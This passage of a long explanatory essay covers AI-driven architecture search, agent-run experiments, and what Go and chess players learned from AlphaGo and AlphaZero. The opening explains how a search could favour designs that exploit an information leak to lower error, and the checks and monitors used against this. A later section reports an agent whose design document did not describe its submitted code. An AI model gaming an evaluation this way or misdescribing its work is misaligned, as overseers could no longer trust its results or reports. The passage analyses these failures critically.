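A language model learns by predicting the next token from those before it. If a bug leaks information from later tokens, the network can copy the answer, and its error drops even though the design is no better. An automated search would favor designs with this bug, much as Thompson's early circuits benefited from his measuring equipment.

ASI-Arch has several defences. Before training, a checking agent looks for ways in which a position could receive information from later ones. During training, a monitor stops runs with suspiciously low error, and the system discards any candidate whose training error is more than 10% below DeltaNet's. At 340 million weights, the team added a causality check. It changes the later tokens in a text and confirms that the network's internal values at earlier positions stay the same. If two texts x and x′ agree up to position t,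 then

$$h_t(x)=h_t(x')$$

must hold, where h_t is the network's internal state at that position. Nobody needs to understand the design to run this test. It covers only the texts and lengths that someone tries, however, so it could miss a leak that appears only at unusual lengths. It also comes after the first stage, where a leak too small to trigger the 10% rule could have influenced which designs became parents.

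Such faults do occur in agent-run research. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyses 10,469 experiments that two language models, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, directed over 27 days. The task was to recognise collisions in dashcam video. The evaluation program loaded the wrong division of the data and scored 8,730 experiments on a contaminated test set. Two other faults made the program ignore the agents' choices, for instance by training with a different formula for penalising errors from the one an agent had selected.

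The agents repaired many crashes, and 52 of their 64 repairs worked the first time. They did not find the silent faults, because they saw only the settings they had requested and the resulting scores. People found and fixed those faults. Until then, the agents drew lessons from comparing settings that had never taken effect.

### Invention and recombination

Xu and colleagues had a language model judge whether each component in the 1,773 designs came from the library of human papers, from the system's analysis of its own earlier experiments, or from neither. Components that it traced to neither source counted as original.

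| Origin | All designs | The 105 selected |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The selected designs contained fewer original ideas and relied more on earlier experiments. They also mostly used gates and convolutions, although some instructions urged the agents to borrow from physics, biology and other fields when ideas became repetitive. These percentages are rough because a language model assigned the labels. The 10.1% may be too high, since the models that wrote the designs were trained on far more papers than the library contains, and an idea labelled original may come from a paper outside it.

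Researchers also define novelty in very different ways. In Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), *From Memorization to Creativity*, a design counts as new if its code differs enough from earlier code. The program splits each piece of code into short overlapping fragments. If A and B are the sets of fragments from two designs, their similarity is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

and the program rejects a design that scores above about 0.9 against an earlier one. By this measure, a language model produced 455 new image networks that also passed an accuracy threshold after one epoch of training. Two programs can differ this much in their text and still use the same idea.

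*ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter definition of novelty to computer hardware, such as processors and memory, designed by four AI agents. A design counted as novel only if it did more than combine up to three known methods and adjust their settings. The only one of 72 code submissions to qualify was GPT-5.5's rule for a cache, a small fast memory that must discard old data to make room for new. The standard rule discards whatever the processor has gone longest without using. GPT-5.5's rule chose what to discard almost at random and performed only 0.91 times as well. Another language model judged the novelty, and each agent had one run per task and setting, so the exact count is unreliable. Familiar methods still produced useful gains. When the agents could test their designs repeatedly in a simulator, three of the four beat the reference designs by an average of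 68% to 75%.

Li makes the strongest claim that agents discovered something new. The best dashcam design combined V-JEPA 2, an existing network that extracts information from video, with Zipformer, a published design for processing sequences. Li says no human had proposed this combination, and reports that the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores. But both parts came from a list of six video and image networks and five sequence processors. The 94% figure also depended on how often the agents had tried each combination, and it fell to 50% when Li used ten experiments from each. Among experiments with V-JEPA 2, the choice of sequence processor explained only 3.5% of the variation, so picking the right existing network mattered far more than the new pairing.

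Li offers a second collision dataset as confirmation, because a different network did best there. But the 31 experiments on that dataset came from random search, so they show that the best network depends on the data, not that agents are good at finding it. The comparison on the original task is a fairer test. After 50 experiments, the agents had reached a score of 0.985 and random search 0.965. Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports 0.9245 for the best design, so these two figures must come from a different measurement. Li also appears to be connected with Orze, the open-source system that ran the experiments.

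Agents sometimes combine parts because people tell them to. In *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery*, Loo and Braga-Neto (2026) had agents design networks that approximate the solutions of physics equations. The planning agents chose to mix families of building blocks in 99.8% of 4,817 decisions, partly because their instructions asked for diversity. When the researchers replaced the language models with simple rules, accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any of the five problems, though with three runs per problem, small differences could easily have gone unnoticed. For one fluid-flow problem, the rules produced a stack of a single block type, which the researchers call the textbook answer. The agents' mixed designs for that problem had fewer than half as many weights, but their designs were larger on three of the other four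 problems.

AgentNAS shows more clearly what a language model contributes. It beat the best published result on 11 of 17 small tasks, and the model's first-stage designs alone did so on ten. The model then turned each design into a search space by listing alternatives for its parts. Within those spaces, random search and evolution each won on three of six tasks. Random search did far worse in an earlier, hand-made space, even with 1,000 trials instead of 160. On a task with tiled photographs, its error was 69.10% in that space and 11.28% in the model's. In image recognition, people had contributed much to the results by narrowing the search space. In AgentNAS the language model narrowed it, presumably with knowledge it had absorbed from human research.

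So far, the agents have mostly recombined known parts, and the one clear departure in ArchEval made things worse. This doesn't make their results trivial, because human designers also build on each other's parts. Gated DeltaNet, for example, combines DeltaNet's memory rule with the kind of gating that Mamba2 uses. The evidence comes from a few kinds of task and particular models, so it doesn't show what later agents will do.

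### Known parts and unproven reasons

A design that recombines known parts is easier to understand, because engineers know what a convolution or a gate does and can look up earlier experiments on it. Jeong and colleagues could describe in ordinary technical terms what the search had changed in networks that predict the results of chess games. The search added gates where the original design had none, and gave one network a way to combine information from neighbouring squares. Nobody could have described Thompson's circuit in such terms, because its parts worked in ways that no engineer had intended.

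Knowing the parts of an architecture doesn't explain why their combination works. ASI-Arch's researcher agent writes its reasons for a design together with the code, before training, so they are hypotheses. A good score doesn't confirm them, since the design may have succeeded because of extra computation, a faster start in training, or luck.

The analyser writes its explanations after training and uses more evidence. It compares designs that differ in only a few components and estimates what each component contributed. Xu and colleagues describe this as approximating an ablation study without extra training runs. But if two designs differ in both a gate and a convolution, the comparison can't separate their effects, and with one training run each, the difference in their results may be noise.

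An agent's explanation may not describe the design it submitted. Wang and colleagues report a case in which an agent had to design a predictor of which way a program would branch. Its design document described a predictor with a single history table, but the code contained two different predictors and a third component that chose between them.

Wang and colleagues also asked agents to predict the performance of their own hardware designs before testing them, which a correct explanation should help them do. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, had a median error of 93%, and the true result fell within its stated range in 15% of cases. It also wrote programs to rank alternative designs, and their median agreement with the simulator was 0.20, where 1 means the correct order and 0 means no relation. Yet the designs it submitted without simulator feedback still beat the reference designs by 21%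 on average, which suggests that an agent can produce good designs without reliably predicting their performance.

The ASI-Arch team has published the code for all 105 designs, so people can test the reasons behind them more directly. They could remove one path or gate at a time from a finalist, retrain each version several times, and give DeltaNet the same amount of computation for comparison.

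## What professional Go players learned from AlphaGo and its successors

When a machine finds a good game strategy, people can copy it and see whether they play better. Professional Go players have done this since 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Records of professional games go back centuries, so researchers can compare how people played before and after AlphaGo.

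In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a group of connected stones comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty intersection next to it. The player who surrounds more territory wins.

### Two networks and a tree search

David Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). AlphaGo's policy network gives each legal move a probability. The team trained it to predict the moves of strong human players in about 30 million positions from an online server. Its value network estimates who will win from a given position. The team trained that network on games that an improved version of the policy network played against itself.

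The tree search uses both networks. The program follows one line of play after another from the current position, and at each step it picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q+c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where Q is the average result of earlier tries with that move, P is its probability according to the policy network, n is how often the program has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. When a line reaches a new position, the program scores it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, rough game played to the end. It then updates Q for the moves that led there. When its time is up, it plays the move it has tried most often.

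Suppose c is 1 and the program has made 100 tries. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 tries and an average result of 0.48. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 20 tries and an average result of 0.55. The formula gives 0.55 for A and 0.60 for B, so the program tries B next, although A's probability from the policy network is six times as high.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started with random weights and learned only from self-play, without the human games used to train earlier versions. It used one network to estimate both the move probabilities and the winner, and it no longer evaluated positions by playing quick simulated games to the end. Beheim (2025) reports in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that its Elo rating was 5,185 and that no human has exceeded 3,900. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600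 against it.

Silver's account of AlphaGo Zero's training, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, suggests that human players already understood a good deal about Go. Over 40 days, AlphaGo Zero found all the joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over a very long time. It later dropped some of them for its own variations, which professionals now study and play.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Pressing a stone down gives the opponent territory along the edge, and more of it on higher lines. Players therefore learned to make this move only on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Silver recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who had helped build AlphaGo and was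 watching in London, recalls that the colleague explaining the match there paused, taken aback. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan might be.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. This was an estimate of how strange the move would look to people, not of how good it was. Neither the estimate nor AlphaGo's search supplied a reason that a person could reuse.

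People explained the move afterwards. Silver says the stone became part of a pattern in the centre that eventually won the game, and that Go players now consider the move reasonable. This explains what the stone did in one game, but it is not a rule for when to play on the fifth line.

It is also hard to tell how much the move contributed to the win. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, replayed the game with KataGo, a free program much stronger than any human. They found the sharpest jump in AlphaGo's chance of winning at move 50, which Lee played. KataGo's estimate already assumes good play by both sides, so a good move leaves it roughly unchanged, while a large jump usually follows a mistake by the opponent. The jump at move 50 therefore doesn't count against move 37.

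### Better moves after 2016

Lee said after the match that AlphaGo had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined whether professionals then found better ones. Match results can't show this, because every win by one professional is a loss for another. The researchers instead used KataGo to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. In each position KataGo chose its own move, then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the human one. If these estimates, in per cent, are w_K and w_H, the quality of the human move is

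$$100-(w_K-w_H)$$

If KataGo estimates a 52% chance of winning with its own move and 49% with the human move, the human move scores 97, which is 100 minus the three-point difference. The average quality of human moves changed little from 1950 to 2016, which surprised the researchers, and then rose clearly.

They also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. This move tends to come later as the database grows, because more sequences have already been played. After 2016, it suddenly started coming earlier.

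Before the engines, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points, though new moves were still no better than familiar ones.

The title of the paper claims more for novelty than these figures support. Each game has only one first new move, so its additional gain of 0.51 points comes to less than 0.01 points per move when spread over 60 moves, while the other moves gained 0.60. Novelty could still have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players handled better. Shin and colleagues leave the question of whether novelty caused the improvement to future research.

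### Watching AlphaGo and using an engine

Players could watch AlphaGo's games from 2016, but they could not run the program. In October 2017, developers released Leela Zero, a free engine modelled on AlphaGo Zero that players could run themselves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) compared play before and after this release, using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. The study used Leela Zero to evaluate the moves. On average, a human move lowered the chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points compared with the engine's choice.

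This gap hardly changed during the nineteen months after Lee's defeat, although DeepMind had published many of AlphaGo's games, including 50 against itself. The gap narrowed markedly once players had Leela Zero. The improvement was visible in the first 50 moves of a game but not in moves 51 to 140.

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) report in *Computers and chess masters* that Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern. Quality of play stayed roughly level until a free engine came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years at a gain of two points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

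South Korean professionals doing military service provide a comparison group. Men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and while they serve, professionals can play at most about one tournament a month and have neither the time nor the computers to study with an engine. Players who went without engine access for at least six months showed no significant improvement. After the release of Leela Zero, the gap narrowed by 0.28 percentage points more for the other players than for the soldiers, with a standard error of 0.09. Between AlphaGo's match and Leela Zero's release, the difference was 0.08 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

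Service itself might hold players back, with or without engines. To check this, the researchers looked at players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match, and found no significant effect. This is reassuring, but the standard error was also 0.09, so the check could easily have missed an effect half as large as the 0.28 points in question.

Shin and colleagues conclude in this 2020 study that players improved only once they could see the engine's "reasoning process" as well as its moves. That phrase overstates what players could see. Leela Zero and the tools built around it show several promising moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the continuation the engine expects, but not the reasons behind them. Players could use these tools to analyze any position, including ones they had recently misplayed, while AlphaGo's published games covered only the positions that had happened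 to arise. If they disagreed with a suggestion, they could enter their own move and see the engine's reply. Having many more answers, in positions they cared about, might have helped them even without any insight into the engine's reasons.

### Openings since 1600

Some players expected the engines to overturn opening theory. Beheim examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found a smaller effect. His main measures use the first two moves, which largely determine what kind of opening follows. To measure variety, he calculated the number of equally common openings that would be as varied as the actual mix. If p_i is the share of games that begin with opening i, this number is

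$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective number of openings is 4 if four openings each account for a quarter of the games, and about 2.6 if one accounts for 70% and the other three for 10% each. Over the whole period, players used 256 different openings, but the effective number was only 11.1.

Variety reached its lowest point in 2012 and increased moderately when the engines arrived. Beheim also measured how much the mix of openings changed from year to year. This change spiked in 2018, then returned to its earlier level, and moves 3 to 5 followed the same pattern. The main families of openings stayed the same. When he mapped games by their first 50 moves, some existing groups of similar games had spread a little since AlphaGo, but no new groups had formed. In the 1930s, by contrast, young professionals in Japan introduced many radically new openings.

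Beheim notes that the self-taught engines largely play the openings people had already settled on, which he takes as evidence that generations of players had found good ones. However, the moves within a family of openings can change even when the family stays in use. The best-known example is the early invasion at the 3-3 point, in which a player enters a corner that the opponent has claimed with a single stone. The invader takes the territory there but lets the opponent build a wall facing the centre. Teachers used to warn against playing it early in the game, but engines do so often, and professionals now commonly do too.

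*The dual edges of AI* (Choi and colleagues, 2025) links the engines to both better knowledge and a narrower range of play. Cerioli and colleagues cite it for players' convergence on fewer patterns. This convergence is compatible with the finding that new moves came earlier. If most players switch to the same rarely used line, few earlier games contain it, so their games soon differ from those in the database even while they resemble each other more.

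### How much of the board hangs together

Cerioli and colleagues looked beyond the opening at what they call strategic tension, the degree to which parts of the board depend on each other. When tension is low, a player can settle each fight separately, but at high tension one move may affect several groups.

For each position, KataGo estimates who will end up owning each point. A program then represents the board as a network that links groups of stones and contested zones (patches of empty points without a clear owner). To measure the links, the program adds a stone at a random empty point, has KataGo estimate the ownership again, and repeats this several times. Two parts of the board get a strong link if their ownership tends to shift at the same time, and the link is stronger if they are close together. The link's strength also depends on how much free space the groups have and how large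 the zones are.

The tension is a single number calculated from all the links, the largest eigenvalue of the table of their strengths. Two parts joined by a link of strength 1 have a tension of 1, and three parts all linked to each other at that strength have a tension of 2. Three pairs with no links between them still have a tension of 1, so a board full of separate fights can have low tension.

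The researchers took games from top tournaments between 1980 and 2026, about 150 for each four-year period, and added up the average tension over the first 200 moves. The total rose over these 47 years. A straight line accounts for 64% of the variation between periods (R² = 0.643), and the trend is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002).

Tension began to rise before AlphaGo. It was roughly level until 2007, started rising around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed above its earlier level. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise began soon after early search programs such as Crazy Stone appeared. But in 2008 such programs could beat professionals only with a head start of seven or more stones, so professionals had little to learn from them. Something else probably raised tension before 2016, and it may have continued to do so afterwards. The straight-line fit can't separate its effect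 from that of AlphaGo and its successors.

Beginners have the highest tension of any human players, even higher than random moves produce, because beginners fight constantly at close quarters. Tension falls as players improve, so Cerioli and colleagues reasonably conclude that general improvement would not explain the rise among professionals. They think professionals learned from engines to leave more of the board unsettled. Since 2016, professionals' tension has been only slightly below that of Leela Zero playing itself.

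Compared with professionals, programs in computer tournaments play closer to the edge, farther from the previous move and less often in contact with enemy stones. Modern professionals have moved slightly in the opposite direction on all three measures. The researchers who made this comparison infer that the rise in tension is unlikely to come from players simply copying where programs place their stones.

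This evidence is weaker than it appears. The tournament programs varied greatly in strength, and many of their games were one-sided. Leela Zero, which professionals could actually study, differs little from people in these habits, so professionals had little to copy from it. Modern professionals also play closer to the previous move, make more contact and capture more stones than earlier ones did. Among beginners, these features tend to occur with high tension. Some of the rise may therefore reflect more fighting rather than better coordination across the board.

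The measure also depends on KataGo, whose estimates determine both the contested zones and the links. Cerioli and colleagues compared its ownership estimates with Leela Zero's in 50 positions and found that they mostly agreed well. But the two engines have similar designs and could make the same mistakes, and KataGo is known to evaluate certain groups of stones incorrectly. Using a different engine might give a different amount of tension for the same games.

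People handle complicated positions less well than engines do. KataGo estimated that while a game was still undecided, modern professionals lost at least three points of territory on 4.4% of their moves, compared with 2.1% for the tournament programs. The professionals' error rate rose from almost zero in the opening to nearly 15% late in the game, perhaps partly because of tiredness and time pressure.

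### New principles or remembered moves

Players may have understood new principles from the engines or memorised good moves, and either would improve their openings. Shin and colleagues made several attempts in 2023 to distinguish between the two.

By move 21, 99% of games differ from all earlier ones, so a player can't have memorised the whole position after that. The quality of moves 21 to 50 still improved. Quality also improved when the researchers excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and when they looked only at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices. They also expanded the database with 600,000 moves from games between engines, dated just before AlphaGo's match. If players had been copying such games, many of their new moves would no longer have counted as new, but the trend hardly changed.

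These tests make it very unlikely that players only recited whole openings, but they don't rule out memory for smaller patterns. Beheim gives the example of two games, from 1916 and 2017, that contain the same five-move sequence at different points. A player can memorize such a sequence and use it in a position that has never occurred before. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice could also have been memorized, because it may be KataGo's second choice or the first choice of the engine the player studied with. And 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves each, far fewer than professionals can generate with their own engines.

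Memorised patterns would also explain why the Korean players improved only in the first 50 moves, where corner patterns recur most often. A general principle about the whole board should help later too. But later play depends more on calculation, which principles may not improve much. If modern middle games are also harder, as the tension measure suggests, a player who gives up no more than before may have become better, but the data don't show whether that happened.

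Copying was common long before the engines. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, criticised an eighth move that had been winning a respectable share of games, and professionals soon stopped playing it. Beheim reports that learners today often hear that a once-usual reply is worse than one first suggested by an engine. Brinkmann and colleagues note that human moves have matched those of an engine like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, and suggest that players are copying its solutions and passing them on.

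Players probably both copy engine moves and come to understand them. They may copy a move first and work out later when it applies, as they did with move 37. Players have also improved outside known sequences, which suggests that some of this knowledge carries over to new positions, but nobody has measured how far.

The evidence that engines caused the improvement is fairly good. Quality rose when engines became available, after more than sixty years of little change, and the soldiers who lacked them did not improve. But nobody assigned access at random, and soldiers also missed the discussions in which other professionals compared what they had learned from their engines. The size of the gain is less certain, because the engines used to measure quality are the same kind that players trained with. A player who picks up an engine's harmless preferences will score higher without playing better.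 When Shin and colleagues checked their measure in 2020, winners had a slightly smaller gap than losers (3.43 points compared with 3.88).

Game records can't show what a player understood, because a memorised move looks the same as one the player worked out. To test understanding, researchers would have to give players unfamiliar positions in which an engine's principle applies, and compare their answers before and after they study that principle. DeepMind later ran a small test of this kind with chess grandmasters, using concepts taken from AlphaZero.

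## Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows about chess

AlphaZero is DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Like its predecessor, it combines one network with a tree search and learned only from self-play, so any human chess idea in it must have come from the game. Researchers at DeepMind and Google searched the network for ideas that people already had, and later for new ones.

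### Probing for human concepts

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the internal activity of AlphaZero's network contains concepts that chess players use. When the network receives a position, each unit outputs a number, its activation. Each of the 20 main layers has 16,384 activations, far too many to interpret one by one, so the researchers trained probes, simple models that predict a concept from the activations of one layer.

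For this purpose, a concept is a formula that assigns a number to any position. The formula for the bishop pair gives 1 if the player to move has bishops on both colours of square, and 0 otherwise. Formulas for vaguer ideas, such as how safe a king is or how freely the pieces can move, came from the engine Stockfish 8, which uses them to score positions. The researchers wrote another 116 formulas themselves. To train a probe for a graded concept such as mobility, they took four steps:

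1. They computed the concept's value c for 100,000 positions from human games.
2. They ran these positions through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations z of one layer.
3. They searched for the weights w and constant b that made w·z + b as close to c as possible.
4. They tested the result on 30,000 other positions.

In the third step, a program minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w\cdot z_n+b-c_n\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert w\rVert_1+|b|\right)$$

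where N is the number of positions and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The L1 norm, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring their signs. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the probe has to rely on a few activations. A more powerful probe might work out the concept for itself from the positions of the pieces, and its success would reveal little about what AlphaZero computes. As controls, the researchers also trained probes directly on the board and on random numbers in place of a concept.

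The researchers scored each probe by r², which is 0 if the probe does no better than always guessing the average and 1 if it is always right. A probe on the tenth layer of the trained network could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75, meaning that its squared errors added up to less than a quarter of those from guessing the average. Other probes could detect whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, or whether the opponent threatened checkmate. The checkmate probe became more accurate from layer to layer, which suggests that the network itself computes some consequences of the next move before any tree search begins.

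AlphaZero trained for a million steps, and researchers could begin to read many concepts from its network at around step 32,000. Its choice of opening moves changed rapidly in the same period. Early in training, its estimate of the result depended mainly on whose pieces were worth more. King safety and mobility became important much later. A second training run gave very similar results.

Some probes failed, especially those for concepts about pawns. The network may lack these concepts, or the information may be spread over more activations than the penalty lets a probe use.

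A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. The probe may be picking up something else that usually occurs with the concept. Researchers often can't vary the concept alone to check, because changing one feature of a chess position tends to change several others.

Probes also find only what someone has written a formula for. Every probe could succeed even if AlphaZero had a thousand ideas that no player had ever had. A probe's mistakes hint at what is missing. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 cases where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange of queens because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop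 halfway, so its network needs to account for the capture. The mistakes therefore reveal a difference in how the two programs divide the work between search and evaluation, but not a new idea about chess.

### Finding a concept without a formula

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that were new to people. A journal version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The researchers call what people know H and what the machine knows M. Probes explore the overlap between the two. The researchers wanted the part of M outside H, so they needed a method that didn't start from a human concept.

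They started from AlphaZero's own choices. In each position, the tree search prefers one line of play and rejects others. The researchers assumed that some concept lies behind the preference and that it corresponds to a vector v, a list of weights for the activations. The larger v·z is, the more strongly the concept is present. They looked for the v with the smallest L1 norm that satisfies

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\qquad\text{for every } t\le T$$

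where z⁺ holds the activations after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻ holds those after t moves of a rejected line, and T is the number of moves they compared. They excluded rejected lines that the search had rated almost as highly as the chosen one. If the purpose of a plan is to prevent something, the inequality points the other way.

Suppose a layer has only two units, with these activations:

| Moves played | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
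|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |

A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, and no vector has a smaller norm. A usable version must therefore require the chosen line to lead by some minimum amount, here 1. The two weights then have to satisfy

$$2v_1+v_2\ge1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2v_1-v_2\ge1$$

The vector (0.6, 0.2) does so and has a norm of 0.8. The best solution is (0.5, 0), with a norm of 0.5. It keeps the unit that was more active in the chosen line both times and drops the one that was more active once and less active once. For AlphaZero, the optimization solves the same problem with thousands of activations. It compares the chosen line with several rejected lines that branch off at different points, which makes a solution that fits only by chance less likely.

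Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. On new positions, the inequalities held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes from a set of puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. When they shifted the network's activations towards the vector for a strategic theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. Unlike probing alone, this provides evidence that such vectors influence AlphaZero's moves.

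### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Most of the vectors the method finds are useless for teaching because they represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where the finished AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version from late in its training chose different moves.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions that best illustrated the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished version's move probabilities in some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on positions unrelated to the concept. Students trained on a useful concept should improve more than the others. This test eliminated 97.6% of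 the concepts.

To test novelty, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those for human games in 7,857, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the k main directions of each set. If E is the error that remains, the novelty score is

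$$E_{\text{human}}(k)-E_{\text{AlphaZero}}(k)$$

and they kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried. That removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

The novelty test is indirect. Masters may know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it, and people may have long known an idea that AlphaZero learned late. The best way to tell whether a concept is new to people is to test whether strong players can already apply it.

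### Four grandmasters

Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each part of the study. They worked at home and wrote down their moves and thoughts.

They first spent two hours on puzzles without help. They then had an hour to study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line and some alternatives. Finally, they spent two hours on new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments gave a wrong reason for it. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

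| Player | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The least improved player gained a single puzzle.

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to e3. White loses nothing by the detour, and it tempts Black into advancing the pawn, which weakens the king's defences. In one continuation, White can then sacrifice the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. The grandmaster called the bishop move clever.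 Before studying the concept, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in none of its four puzzles, and afterwards in two of four.

The researchers' paper opens with a puzzle whose solution is a queen retreat. White's pieces are active on the right side of the board, and most players would continue there by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, bringing the queen back to White's first row on its way to c4, and regroups the other pieces to attack on the left. The researchers explain that White cannot break through on the right and that the queen move is the only way to keep an advantage. A grandmaster who analysed the position missed the queen move and captured the pawn, believing that White could do no better than equalise.

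The players described some of AlphaZero's moves as "something new" or "not natural". One player sacrificed a bishop where AlphaZero made a quiet pawn move, and later called the sacrifice "too emotional". Schut and colleagues conjecture that people learn rules such as "bring your king to safety", which shape the moves they look for, and that AlphaZero has no such rules and can more easily give up a piece or switch to the other side of the board.

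Teaching did not always work. One concept involved giving up material for more space. Before studying this concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the puzzles for it, but afterwards rejected AlphaZero's move in another.

The researchers also compared the new vectors with labelled human concepts to see which tended to occur in the same positions. The bishop concept had strong links to "space" and "recapture". But the graph contained 29% of all possible links, so a link to a familiar concept is weak evidence of what a new one means. Nobody has stated these concepts as rules that a player could follow.

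### How much the grandmasters learned

All four players improved, which would happen by chance about one time in 16 if each was equally likely to get better or worse. The study had no control group, so even a real improvement could have several causes. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got used to the format. The players may also have learned AlphaZero's general style from an hour with its analysis, without learning the particular concepts. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero's play well because he had helped McGrath and colleagues study it.

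The experiment doesn't show that the study's method of finding concepts teaches players more than ordinary work with an engine, because no second group of grandmasters studied AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions before taking the same test. Schut and colleagues did make this kind of comparison when they taught networks, by training some student networks on unrelated positions. Michie's strongest criterion for machine learning requires a similar comparison. Like the Go professionals who used Leela Zero, the grandmasters saw moves and continuations without stated reasons.

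The test's measure of success, agreement with AlphaZero's moves, is also questionable. In one endgame puzzle, AlphaZero's move forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves also kept the draw safe while giving the opponent chances to go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "Practically definitely a wrong move." AlphaZero trains against an equally strong opponent, so it gains nothing from setting problems for a weaker one. A player who learned to copy it here would score higher on the test but might do worse in a tournament. In another drawn position, several moves were equally good, but players lost credit if they chose a different one from AlphaZero.

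The scoring may also have missed some learning. After studying the concepts, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, and received no credit. A fairer test would check whether the players used the ideas successfully in later games.

The study does show, more narrowly, that strong players found interesting and partly unfamiliar ideas in teaching positions the researchers had selected by looking inside a network, without a human concept to guide them. The endgame table in Toronto gave masters perfect moves but no way to pick out positions that shared an idea.

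### Tracing a decision through a network

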